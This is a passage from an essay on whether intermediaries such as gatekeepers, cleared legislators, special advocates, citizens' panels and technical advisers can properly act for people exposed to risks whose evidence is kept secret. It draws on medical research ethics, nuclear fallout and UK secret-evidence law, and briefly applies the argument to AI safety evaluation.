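Delegation fits better. Suppose Joan and her colleagues elect an engineer and all agree to let him decide whether the plant is safe enough for them to keep working, and the plant lets him read its records in confidence. They have authorised him and can replace him. He eats lunch with them and knows roughly what an extra $2,000 a year means to each of them. His understanding could then stand in for theirs, especially if anyone who distrusts his decision can still resign.

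The arrangement could work for many more people, since a union can have a million members, but it would fail if Peter didn't sign. The engineer would have no authority over him, yet a leak would still reach his house. To cover everyone exposed, the delegation would have to be unanimous. Otherwise, binding the people who refused would need some justification other than their own consent.

### Gatekeepers who agree for a group

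Medical researchers face the same difficulty in *cluster-randomised trials*, which assign whole schools, hospitals or villages to one treatment or another. If a trial changes how a town treats its water, a resident can't avoid the change by declining to sign a form. Researchers have therefore asked *gatekeepers*, such as mayors, head teachers and medical directors, to agree on behalf of the group.

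Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, examined 300 randomly chosen published trials. Only 69 of the reports clearly identified a gatekeeper, although 95% of the 181 authors who answered a later survey said there had been one. Some gatekeepers only helped researchers find people, some advised on local customs, and others consented on people's behalf. In a Canadian study of an exercise programme, for example, teachers consented for schoolchildren whether or not the parents had agreed to let researchers measure their children.

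Often the gatekeeper was in charge of the group for unrelated reasons. *Ethical and regulatory issues of pragmatic cluster randomized trials* describes a trial of longer dialysis sessions that went ahead because two companies that owned dialysis units allowed it, so company executives were in effect the gatekeepers. Patients could at least opt out. In another trial, described in *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research*, the directors of surgical training programmes agreed to let researchers vary the limits on working hours. The researchers randomised 117 programmes and did not ask the trainee surgeons for consent, because everyone in a programme had to follow the same schedule. Peter is in the position of the trainees rather than the dialysis patients.

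Gallo and colleagues argue that gatekeepers generally have no authority to consent for individuals. The members of a group are mostly competent, so a gatekeeper could consent for them only if they had authorised him to, which they rarely have. He also usually doesn't know their individual wishes or values. Britain's Medical Research Council had been more willing to let gatekeepers enrol a group, but even it conceded in its guidelines that a gatekeeper's agreement was not "truly equivalent" to individual consent.

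The same research group brought together a panel of 19, including ethicists, trial specialists and consumer representatives, to write the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012). The statement says gatekeepers should not provide proxy consent. They may give *permission* for a group to take part if the trial could substantially affect the group's interests, but researchers must still obtain individual consent wherever it is required. An ethics committee can waive individual consent only if the research would otherwise be impossible and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life.

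A gatekeeper's permission counts only if he has legitimate authority. According to Weijer and colleagues, this depends on whether his position gives him power over this kind of decision and whether the group's members recognise that power. An elected mayor might qualify. Voters gave him general authority and can remove him at the next election, and he probably knows what most of them care about, though not what each would choose. A technical expert unknown to the town would not qualify, however well she understood the evidence.

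The distinction between permission and consent seems to apply easily to imposed risks. If a town council agreed to a chemical plant, it would have given the town's permission, but Peter could still truthfully say that he never consented. It is harder to apply Gallo and colleagues' rule that a trial should not go ahead if it qualifies for neither consent nor a waiver. Researchers can usually accept that outcome, but a government planning a power station or an airport can't, so it has to rely on permission more heavily than researchers do and has more reason to care whether the body giving permission is legitimate.

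The Ottawa Statement's guidance is not settled. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications to prepare for an update to the Statement and identified 24 gaps, three of them about gatekeepers.

### Emergency research without consent

Since 1996, American rules have allowed researchers in some emergency trials to expose patients to more than minimal risk without anyone's consent. *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements*, an older guidance document, describes these patients as people who "can neither give informed consent nor actively refuse enrollment". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wrote the rule, called it a "narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996). The patient's life must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory,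 and the research must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. There must also be too little time to get a relative's consent, and no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance.

Researchers must consult representatives of the community beforehand and publicise the trial before it starts and after it ends. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in a trial of 2,365 critically ill adults who needed a breathing tube. The trial compared ketamine and etomidate, two sedatives that hospitals already used when inserting the tube. Before enrolling patients, staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms. They also invited more than 200 local groups to meetings, and 156 people attended town halls and 82 attended smaller discussions. Each site spent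 an average of 139 hours of staff time and about $18,822.

About 92% of the people surveyed either agreed with running the trial without consent or were indifferent. If the patients in the trial had similar opinions, about 8% of them, or roughly 190 people, would have objected.

People who objected in advance could wear an opt-out bracelet. The trial's website, which explained how to get one, had about 16,000 visitors, while people in the enrolling regions saw the social media advertisements more than 1.2 million times. Most people who might one day need a breathing tube probably never learned that they could refuse. According to *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, researchers in such trials also notify relatives as soon as they can, and the patient or a relative then decides whether the patient stays in the trial. By then, the patient has usually already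 received the critical treatment.

The community representatives have no authority from the patient and no vote on the trial, so Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* is too generous when it says that through this process "in essence the community 'consents'". The ethics board must consider their views, according to *Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention*, but it makes the decision. A 2008 review, *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, points out that researchers don't have to show how successful the consultation was. Consultation is still useful, because the people in the smaller discussions, many of whom had experienced critical illness themselves or with a relative, changed how staff explained the trial to families.

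The case for the emergency exception is that the patient is unconscious, may die within minutes and may be saved by the treatment. Most people living with an imposed risk are not in that position. *Conducting Research in Disease Outbreaks* argues that the exception doesn't cover even research during an epidemic, because it exists for individual patients who need immediate treatment and can't consent. Peter is awake, has years to think about the plant and gets nothing from it. Consultation could give him a voice, but the emergency exception gives no reason to ignore his refusal.

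### The Tuskegee panel of 1969

A panel of experts can understand the evidence and still fail the people it makes decisions for. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed untreated. Staff told the men they had "bad blood" and let them believe they were receiving treatment. When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the researchers did not offer it to them.

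Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service in San Francisco, began complaining about the study in 1966. In February 1969 the agency then running it, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, convened a panel, mostly of physicians, to consider whether it should continue. All but one of the doctors reviewing it opposed treating the men. Some feared that penicillin would cause a dangerous reaction in elderly patients who had had the disease for decades. The agency also obtained the support of local medical societies. The Associated Press reported the study in July 1972, and the government stopped it that autumn. The next year, a new federal panel concluded that the study had been ethically unjustified from the start.

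The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study had not authorised the 1969 panel, and neither they nor their families had a seat on it. They couldn't have dismissed it because they didn't know it existed. The panel knew a lot about syphilis, and it might have been right that penicillin was too dangerous for some of the men. In that case a doctor could have explained the danger to each man and let him weigh it against the danger of the disease. The researchers examined the men regularly, so they could easily have found them.

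The main reason for caution in applying the Tuskegee case to millions of people is that the researchers could have told the men the truth, so nobody needed a proxy. A risk-imposer with dangerous secrets may not have that option. The way the agency used the panel is still relevant. The agency chose the reviewers, and once they approved, it could continue with their support, even though nobody involved was answerable to the men.

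### Classified experiments on people

In a classified experiment, by contrast, investigators may have a legitimate reason not to tell volunteers everything. In 1995 ACHRE, the committee on radiation experiments, recommended safeguards for such experiments rather than a ban. It wanted an independent panel of experts and citizens from outside the government, all with security clearances, to review each project. It also wanted every subject to give informed consent, without exemptions or waivers, and to know which agency was sponsoring the work and that some of it was classified.

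President Clinton adopted much of this in a March 1997 memorandum, which told federal agencies to write new protections into their rules. The new rules would bar agencies from waiving consent for classified research. Investigators would have to tell volunteers that a project was classified and, normally, who sponsored it. The sponsor could stay anonymous only if the research posed minimal risk and naming the agency might compromise intelligence sources or methods. The board reviewing a secret project would need at least one cleared member from outside the government, and any member who opposed the project could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the White House science office.

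The cleared reviewers are intermediaries, but neither ACHRE nor the memorandum let their understanding replace the volunteer's. The reviewers would examine the parts of the project he couldn't see, and he would still have to understand enough to agree, much as volunteers in a drug trial consent before a data monitoring committee starts reading the confidential results. If secrecy prevented investigators from telling him what might happen to his body, they could not use him in the experiment, even with the reviewers' approval.

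Volunteers don't choose these reviewers and can't dismiss them, and the reviewers may know nothing about any particular volunteer's values. This is tolerable because each volunteer can refuse to take part, so a mistake by the reviewers doesn't commit anyone to participating.

ACHRE proposed cleared reviewers as an extra safeguard for people who could already refuse. No government could give that power to millions of people downwind of a weapons test. If it kept the reviewers without the consent and cited ACHRE in support, it would be using them for a job they weren't designed for. Something would have to replace the power to refuse, and the nearest equivalent in the cluster trials was permission from a political authority that the group's members recognised. Such an authority would need to see the secret evidence before its permission gave people much protection.

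## Representatives who see secret evidence

Elected legislators are an obvious choice for this role because voters recognise their authority and some have security clearances. British courts instead use a *special advocate*, a cleared lawyer who reads secret evidence on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see it. Both jobs deal with official secrets, so they are a more direct test than hospital proxies of premise 2 of the stand-in argument, that the intermediary properly acts for the exposed people.

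### What it takes to represent someone

Political theorists still use the distinctions Pitkin (1967) drew in *The Concept of Representation*. *Authorisation* is how a representative gets her position, for example by winning an election. *Accountability* is her constituents' power to punish her if they dislike what she does, usually by voting her out. Someone can satisfy both conditions and still be a poor representative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, these formal arrangements provide no standard for judging how well she does the job.

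Pitkin distinguished two meanings of representing people. A representative *stands for* people if she resembles or symbolises them, and *acts for* them if she looks after their interests. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* compares these to two German verbs, *darstellen* (to portray) and *vertreten* (to act on someone's behalf). A rancher on a fallout review board would stand for other ranchers even if he did nothing for them, and a radiation scientist who had never raised sheep could still act for them.

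People also disagree about whose opinion a representative should follow. A *delegate* does what her constituents want, and a *trustee* does what she thinks best. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke was a trustee, and told the voters of Bristol that once they had elected him he was a member of Parliament, not of Bristol. On Pitkin's reading, Burke could take this view because he thought interests did not depend on anyone's opinion of them. That is plausible for a child's thyroid, which fallout damages whatever her parents think, but less plausible for the choice between Joan's extra $2,000 a year and her safety, since the right answer depends partly on what Joan wants.

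Secrecy makes representatives act more like trustees, because people can't tell a delegate what they think of measurements they have never seen. They could still give her standing instructions, such as to oppose any test likely to give a child more than a certain dose, which she could follow without revealing the measurements. But such instructions only cover dangers people have already thought of, and few parents in St. George would have thought of the danger from milk.

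A trustee usually owes people an explanation when she goes against their wishes. The encyclopedia describes Pitkin as wanting to preserve the tension between the two roles rather than settle it in favour of one. On Pitkin's account, a representative may overrule her constituents if she can give them a good reason, which she can't do if the reason is in a secret file.

Most outside safety evaluators are in a weaker position than any legislator, because the people exposed to the risk did not appoint them and cannot dismiss them. *Self-Authorized Representatives* asks how to judge people who claim to represent others without an election, and warns that their democratic legitimacy is much harder to establish. An evaluator might act for the exposed people very well, but she would need to show it by some means other than their votes.

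### Legislators with security clearances

The United States had a cleared committee for nuclear weapons almost from the start. In 1946 Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could question AEC officials in secret, and it could make evidence public, as it did in long hearings on fallout in 1957.

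The committee's members were elected, but a family living downwind in St. George could vote for only two senators and one congressman, so at least fifteen of the eighteen members answered to other voters. Most of those voters got whatever protection the bomb provided and very little of the fallout. Some members also wanted more weapons, and one early chairman, Brien McMahon, had urged President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. A national committee acts for both Joan and Peter, so if most voters are in Joan's position, it may represent Peter badly even while it represents the nation well.

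Members of the congressional intelligence committees have had a different problem, because they could not tell voters what they knew. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began intercepting some communications without warrants, and the White House told only a few members of Congress. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, saw some of the evidence. He wrote to the vice-president by hand in 2003 that he could not properly evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the rules prevented him from consulting his staff.

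Most of his colleagues on the Senate committee learned of the programme from the press. One of them, Ron Wyden, complained, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee" (quoted in Sagar, 2007, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*).

Wyden was later in Rockefeller's position. By 2011 he knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. He told the Senate that people would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but he did not say what the interpretation was. The Constitution would probably have protected him from prosecution for a speech in the Senate, though his colleagues could have expelled him. His warning gave voters a reason to worry, but they had almost no facts to argue with until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the details in 2013.

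After the leak, the overseers' knowledge was used to defend the programme. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, points out that the president, the responsible members of Congress and a secret court had all sanctioned it. He concludes that it may have been repugnant but was not an abuse of power. He may be right legally, but he treats the approval of a few briefed legislators as the public's, although the public had heard nothing and some of those legislators had objected.

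### Overseers whom nobody can check

Sagar thinks better briefings would not solve the problem. He calls oversight by legislators and judges on citizens' behalf *mediation*, and he accepts that some of its faults are practical. The executive controls the files and has reason to tell its allies more than its critics. Judges can review classified documents when citizens request them, but he cites a legal scholar who found that they had upheld the government's refusal in nearly all of the hundreds of cases since 1974. Reform could help, and Sagar mentions that Germany, Norway and Canada give their overseers more access.

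His deeper objection is that the overseers also work in secret, so citizens who feared that officials would abuse secrecy now have to fear that the overseers will. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that if legislators conspired against the public, at least one honest member would notice and warn his constituents. A member of a secret committee can't be free to do this, because the committee is meant to decide as a group what to reveal. A majority from the president's party may collude with him, and a majority from the opposition may withhold or reveal secrets for partisan reasons. Some committees will be honest, but citizens can't tell which ones, and Sagar concludes that citizens lack the information "necessary for rational trust".

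This is a problem for the stand-in argument because Premise 2 could be true of an intermediary even if the exposed people have no good reason to believe it, and they can't sensibly choose to rely on someone they have no reason to trust.

The citizen's position probably need not be as bad as Sagar suggests. People can learn something from an overseer's statement without seeing the file, if they know who made it and what she stood to gain. If a nominee of the Utah ranchers and an AEC scientist had read the same measurements and signed the same account of them, their two signatures would have been better evidence than the scientist's alone. A committee could also let any member say publicly that she disagrees, without giving details. This would restore part of Hamilton's safeguard, although Wyden's experience shows how little such a statement can convey.

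Another way of checking overseers is to open the files later. Jeremy Bentham favoured this because the harm from publicity usually ends while the good continues. Sagar objects that officials can destroy the documents first, as they did during the Iran-Contra affair, and that the executive decides when the danger has passed. He also cites Tocqueville's remark that democracies learn from their mistakes, but often too late. Delay is especially serious when the harm is physical. ACHRE gave a good account in 1995 of what the AEC had known in the 1950s, but it came too late to stop the children from drinking the milk.

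The political theorist Dennis Thompson had proposed an answer to this kind of worry before Sagar wrote. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), he and Amy Gutmann argued that a government may keep the details of a policy secret if citizens know about the policy and know that some of its details are secret. Citizens can then decide in advance whether to accept this, and review the details afterwards. Thompson developed the idea in a 1999 article, arguing that secrecy can be legitimate if the decision to keep the secret is made through a public process.

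Thompson's test would have allowed some secrets in Nevada and ruled out others. Congress could have debated openly whether the AEC should conceal the design of its bombs, and would no doubt have said yes. The secrecy Los Alamos wanted for the higher dose limit would have failed the test, because the limit was itself part of the policy.

Sagar replies that some secrets lose their value as soon as anyone admits they exist. The executive also decides how much it can safely say in defence of secrecy, so its reasons may be too general to discuss. His example is the American intelligence budget. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that publishing even a single total would start a debate about why it had gone up or down, which would soon lead to a description of the agencies' activities. But the government has published a total every year since 2007 and the agencies still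 keep most of their activities secret, so officials' predictions about the harm openness will do deserve some scepticism.

Thompson's proposal also works better for hazards than for spying. A surveillance programme may depend on its targets not knowing about it, whereas people generally know that a chemical plant or a weapons range is there. But the proposal can't protect a minority. If the whole country had decided, after an excellent public debate, that the AEC should keep the fallout figures for southern Utah secret, the secrecy would have had democratic authority, but the people of St. George would still have had nobody acting for them in particular.

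### How a special advocate works

A special advocate represents only one side, so she doesn't have to weigh one person's interests against another's. British law has used special advocates since 1997, at first in immigration cases that involved national security, and since 2013 in civil cases generally. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts only 13 applications to use secret evidence under the 2013 law in the year to June 2025, 12 of them from ministers.

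The details vary from one kind of case to another, but the procedure usually goes like this.

1. A minister tells the court that she wants to rely on *closed material*, meaning evidence that she will show to the judge but not to the other party. A Law Officer, one of the government's senior legal advisers, appoints a cleared lawyer as special advocate.
2. The advocate talks to the excluded person and his ordinary lawyers, who have seen only the open evidence.
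3. The government gives the advocate the closed material. From then on, she generally can't communicate with him about the case unless the court allows it.
4. She challenges the secrecy, arguing that the government should disclose particular documents or give him a *gist*, which is a summary full enough for him to respond to.
5. The court holds a closed hearing without him or his lawyers, at which she cross-examines the government's witnesses and argues his side.
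6. The judge decides, often writing one judgment that he can read and another that he can't.

The third step explains most of the trouble, because the advocate can talk freely to the man only before she sees the secret evidence, when she doesn't yet know what to ask him. A judge quoted in the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) said that without the man's help she can still attack the reliability of the evidence, find contradictions in it and suggest innocent explanations. But she can't supply facts that only he knows, and she may not think of the true explanation.

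In Pitkin's terms, the advocate acts for the excluded person but isn't accountable to him. Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, explains that Law Officers appoint advocates to represent a person's interests, and that advocates don't take instructions from him as ordinary lawyers do. Some of the terrorism suspects whom Britain detained without trial after 2001 distrusted the arrangement because the Law Officers also advised the ministers who had detained them, and a few refused to take part. In 2005 a parliamentary committee recommended letting excluded people choose from a list of cleared lawyers, and almost all now do.

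Chamberlain considers this choice necessary but not sufficient because, as the case before him showed, the advocate also needs practical support from people independent of the government. In that case, Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, alleges that British intelligence agencies were complicit in his torture. His special advocate, Rachel Toney, had earlier represented another prisoner with a similar claim and still had the closed files from that prisoner's case. She used them to argue for wider disclosure, and in December 2025 the judge ruled in her favour. The next month, government legal staff entered her office and took material from her safe, including privileged documents, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*.

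Al-Libi and the special advocates allege that the agencies wanted an advantage in the litigation. Al-Libi's solicitors, Bhatt Murphy (2026), report that the agencies have since accepted that Toney did nothing improper and may use all the material. The files were valuable because Toney could compare what the government had disclosed in two related cases, which neither prisoner's own lawyers could do. An intermediary that sees many secret files may notice things that no single exposed person would, if it can keep its notes.

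Advocates can also address the public without revealing secrets, by refusing to serve. In April 2024, 25 advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they would not accept new appointments until the government dealt with defects in the system. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that they were still waiting for a response to a review published in November 2022. The government responded in May 2024.

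### The right to a gist

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case brought by eleven of the men detained after 2001, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain faced an emergency and had good reason to protect its sources. The judges also thought special advocates could do a lot to make up for the secrecy. But they held that an advocate could not do this "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

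The court gave the example of a man whom the government accuses of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can answer that he was somewhere else and name people who saw him, even if he never learns who informed on him. If the government alleges only that he is involved with extremists, all he can do is deny it. The court decided that a hearing is unfair if the open case consists purely of general assertions and the decision depends solely or to a decisive degree on secret evidence. Some of the eleven won on this point and others lost, depending on how specific the open allegations against them had been.

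Four months later, nine judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the ruling to *control orders*, which severely restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. The open case against one of the three men before them, known as AF, consisted mainly of links with extremists, for which he had given innocent explanations. Everyone agreed that it did not justify the order. The real case against him was secret. The lower-court judge had found that AF's advocates did all they reasonably could but were ineffective without his instructions. Another of the men, AE, had to answer the claim that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree".

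The difficult question was what to do when secret evidence seems too strong to answer. The Court of Appeal had let judges take that apparent strength into account, but Lord Justice Sedley dissented. He wrote that it is "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable when you have heard only one side. Most lawyers, he said, have seen apparently cast-iron evidence collapse after ten minutes of well-informed questioning.

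The House of Lords decided that a controlled person must always know enough to instruct his advocate, however strong the secret evidence is. Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment, did not think the looser rule would have produced many wrong results. His main reasons were that a judge can't reliably distinguish an overwhelming case from a misunderstanding the suspect could clear up, that the suspect and his family will resent a penalty nobody explains, and that the public needs to see justice done "rather than being asked to take it on trust".

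Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he thought Britain had to follow the European court's decision, which he believed was wrong. In his experience, evidence that an experienced tribunal finds irrefutable usually is irrefutable, and he thought the rule might destroy the control order system. A defender of expert intermediaries could reasonably raise the same worry. If a good inspector is right nearly every time, comments from the exposed people will seldom change her conclusion. But it is hard to estimate how often they would change it when the people who might have corrected her never learn what she concluded.

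If the government refuses to comply with the rule, it can keep the evidence secret but can't rely on it, and the court must quash the order if it depends on that evidence. Baroness Hale had observed in an earlier case that the authorities often find they can disclose more than they first thought when courts push them.

The right to a gist doesn't extend to every case with secret evidence. In 2026 Chamberlain held that it did not apply when Fahad Ansari, a solicitor, challenged the police for seizing and searching his phone under a terrorism law. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Policing Disclosure* (2026), he also rejected an intermediate level of disclosure for cases that fall short of the full right. Grave consequences alone do not guarantee a gist either. Jay (2026), in *C3, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*, describes a British woman and three of her children in a Syrian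 camp with appalling conditions. The government had refused on security grounds to help bring them home, and it argued that the case did not concern the kind of legal right that requires a gist.

### A gist of a safety result

The same test could apply to a confidential safety result. A gist would have to be specific enough for the people exposed to the risk to tell the intermediary something that might change her conclusion. The invented examples below show how much more a gist can convey than the usual reassurance.

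| | Reassurance | Gist | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout in St. George | Doses were within the permitted limits | A resident's lifetime dose may reach 6 roentgens, and nobody has yet estimated the dose to children who drink local milk | The design of the bomb |
| Joan and Peter's plant | The yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 | That figure assumes two trained operators on every night shift | The chemical process |
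| An AI model | The safeguards are adequate | The model could help an amateur make one type of biological weapon, but testers think an amateur couldn't get past its filters | The questions the testers used |

People could answer each of these gists. A mother in St. George could say that her family keeps a cow. Joan could say that the second operator usually goes home at midnight. A computer scientist with no access to the company could show that amateurs already know how to get past the filters. If they were given the corresponding reassurances instead, they could only decide whether to believe them.

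So a gist should include the assumptions that the exposed people can correct, particularly those about how they live and work. It should also report serious disagreement among the experts. The Utah ranchers would have read the AEC's report on their sheep very differently if it had mentioned the dissent among the agency's own advisers.

The courts distinguish between an allegation and its source. Similarly, exposed people have to understand a harm themselves but can leave the technical evidence for it to someone else. Lord Hope admitted that an allegation can't always be separated from its source, and safety results raise the same problem. If naming the type of weapon would help an attacker, the gist would have to be vaguer, and so less useful to the people exposed.

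The intermediary must also be able to hear answers from the people she represents. A special advocate mostly loses contact with the person she represents once she has read the secret file, because a careless question could give a secret away. Under the same rule, a safety inspector would learn about the night shift only if Joan happened to mention it before the inspector read the file. It would be better, though still imperfect, for the inspector to hide the important question among a few dozen about daily life at the plant, or to put her questions to a small group of cleared residents.

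### Where the comparison with a trial fails

Secret evidence about a controlled person concerns his own life, which he knows better than anyone. Evidence about a reactor or an AI model is mostly about the machine, and Peter couldn't tell a representative anything about the metallurgy of a valve. The argument that a representative needs instructions is therefore weaker for the technical parts of a safety result. It remains strong for the parts that depend on how people behave, and for the question of how much risk they would accept.

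An intermediary for a million people will also receive conflicting instructions, a problem that an advocate for one man doesn't have. The government can give AF a gist of the evidence without publishing it, but a gist given to everyone exposed to a risk will also reach potential attackers. Safety gists will therefore sometimes have to be less detailed than the ones courts require, even though the people receiving them are not suspected of anything.

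In court, moreover, the advocate argues for one side, the government's lawyers argue for the other, and an independent judge who has read everything decides the case. A safety evaluator often investigates the risk, weighs the evidence and announces the conclusion, and some AI companies' terms allow the company to remove passages before she publishes. Nobody has the job of arguing that Peter should be left alone. An arrangement closer to the British one would appoint a cleared advocate for the exposed people, separate from the evaluator, and have somebody else decide between the advocate and the risk-imposer.

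The two situations differ most when the secret can't be summarised. AF's control order would end, because the government had to justify restricting him and could not use evidence he had no chance to answer. A plant or a weapons test normally goes ahead unless someone with authority stops it, so whoever imposes the risk loses nothing by staying silent. To give exposed people the protection the courts gave AF, a regulator would have to disregard any secret reassurance that came without an adequate gist, and refuse permission if the case for safety depended on it.

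## Who chooses the intermediary

Almost everyone excluded from secret evidence in a British court now picks their own special advocate from a list. People exposed to a hazard seldom get to choose their intermediary. The risk-imposer usually chooses, as AI companies do with their reviewers, or the government does. The exposed people could choose instead, or the intermediary could be selected by lottery. In Pitkin's terms, whoever chooses the intermediary authorises her, and can often hold her to account by replacing her. Who chooses therefore matters a great deal to whether she properly acts for the exposed people.

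A risk-imposer can influence the result simply by choosing who assesses the risk, without bribing or pressuring anyone. Suppose five honest engineers would put the yearly chance of death from a leak at Joan and Peter's plant at 1 in 2,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000, because they make different assumptions about tired operators. If the owners know the engineers' reputations, they will probably hire the last one, whose honest estimate is one-fifth of the middle one.

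A government that chooses the intermediary can at least claim that voters elected it. But it may want the risky activity to go ahead, and most of its voters may live far from the danger, as they did during the nuclear tests in Nevada.

### Panels chosen by lot

A lottery takes the choice away from both. In 2012 the political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed that panels of randomly chosen citizens, often called *minipublics*, could serve as *trusted information proxies*. A panel studies a question that most voters have no time for, and voters use its conclusions as a guide.

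Warren and Gastil (2015) argue in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* that people have good reason to trust someone on a subject if he shares their interests and is competent. Politicians often know the subject but have a side to defend. A lottery mostly selects ordinary citizens, who care less about defending a side but know less, and the panel then teaches them the subject. Warren and Gastil add that trusting a panel is a judgement, which a voter can make well or badly, so they are not asking for the deference that Burke expected of his voters.

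In 2004, British Columbia's government asked a citizens' assembly whether the province should change its voting system. *An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (Redekop, 2005) reports that organisers chose a man and a woman more or less at random from each of 79 districts, then added two Aboriginal members and a chairman. The assembly spent months studying voting systems and holding public hearings. More than 90% of members backed a rather complicated system called the single transferable vote. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed.

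Most of those voters knew little about the new system. Cutler, Johnston and colleagues (2009), in *Deliberation, information, and trust*, studied how they decided, and Warren and Gastil summarise the results. About three-fifths of voters mainly wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like themselves who had the public interest in mind. A more educated group also asked whether the assembly's members were competent. The more voters knew about the assembly, the more likely they were to answer yes to these questions and vote for its proposal. When the province repeated the referendum in 2009, after most people had forgotten the assembly, support fell to 39%.

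This is the best evidence that people will rely partly on a panel's understanding instead of their own. But it is only a correlation, and people who already disliked the old system may have followed the assembly more closely. Pilon, in *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia*, also doubts the usual explanation of the two votes. He points out that public knowledge was low both times and puts more weight on political elites' manipulation of the process.

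Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review offers better experiments. Since 2010, its panels of 20 to 24 voters have each studied one ballot measure for up to five days and written a one-page statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it sends to voters. One of the first panels considered Measure 73, which raised minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. Gastil (2017), in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*, reports that around 70% of voters supported the measure in September, but the panel opposed it by 21 to 3. The measure still passed, but in an online experiment, about two-thirds of people who hadn't seen the panel's statement favoured it, compared with 40% of those who had read it.

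One reason may be that many voters never saw the statement. Even in 2014, only 54% of voters surveyed by telephone had heard of the review, and two-thirds of that group, or about 36% of all those surveyed, had read its statements.

Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, tested whether such statements work because readers trust the panel. Before the November 2018 election, they surveyed 203 people around Portland, 613 in Massachusetts and 745 in California. They showed randomly chosen groups the official pamphlet, a panel's statement or both. They also explained what a minipublic was and asked how much respondents would trust one with various responsibilities. A quarter would trust one to make decisions on behalf of the wider public, 39% would not, and the rest were unsure.

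The statements had mixed effects. Around Portland, support for a housing bond was 54% among people who saw only the pamphlet and 36% among those who also saw the statement. In Massachusetts the statement made people better informed but didn't change how they meant to vote. Where a statement had an effect, people who distrusted minipublics responded about as much as people who trusted them. Telling Californians that the panel was randomly selected didn't increase their trust in minipublics, and telling them that it had heard from advocates on both sides slightly reduced it.

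The three samples were fairly small for detecting such differences, and a later analysis of more surveys found that trust mattered somewhat. But if trust matters only a little, the Oregon panels persuaded people mainly by giving them facts and arguments, which readers could assess for themselves. A panel that had read a secret file could say little more than that it had seen the evidence and was satisfied, so readers could rely only on their trust in the panel. The British Columbia voters who supported a system they didn't understand are a closer comparison, but even they could have attended the assembly's hearings or read its materials online.

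A lottery also treats a small exposed group badly. If a fraction *q* of the population is exposed, the chance that a random panel of *n* people includes none of them is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1% of the population lives downwind, a randomly selected panel of 24 has a 79% chance of including nobody from there. A panel of 160 has a 20% chance, and would include between one and two such people on average. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) may have found a mild effect of this kind of underrepresentation. They pooled 13 experiments with 10,872 respondents. Among white respondents, the share of confidently correct answers was about 10 percentage points higher for those who had read a panel's statement than for those who had not. Among Hispanic respondents, it was 7 points higher. Ársælsson and Gastil suggest that minority readers may doubt whether a small panel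 in a mostly white state considered their concerns, but they did not test this directly.

One remedy is to hold the lottery only among the exposed people, if anyone can list them. If the evidence is secret, each person drawn would need a security clearance, and those who received one would no longer be a random sample.

### Advisers who answer to the exposed people

Exposed people could instead hire an expert. Since 1986 the United States has offered technical assistance grants to communities near Superfund sites, the badly polluted places on a federal clean-up list. A local group can get an initial grant of up to $50,000 to hire its own technical adviser, who reads the Environmental Protection Agency's studies, explains them at meetings and helps residents comment on the clean-up plan. Groups that the polluter set up or pays for are not eligible.

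The adviser closely resembles the engineer whom Joan's colleagues elected. The residents choose him, tell him what worries them and can replace him. But he mostly explains documents that the agency has released, and the group can't spend the grant on new sampling or a lawsuit. If the agency never tested the soil behind the school, he can point that out but can't use the grant to test it. Each site also normally gets only one grant, so neighbours who disagree have to share an adviser. A version for secret evidence would need a list of cleared experts, like the list of special advocates, and perhaps two advisers where people's interests conflict as sharply as Joan's and Peter's do.

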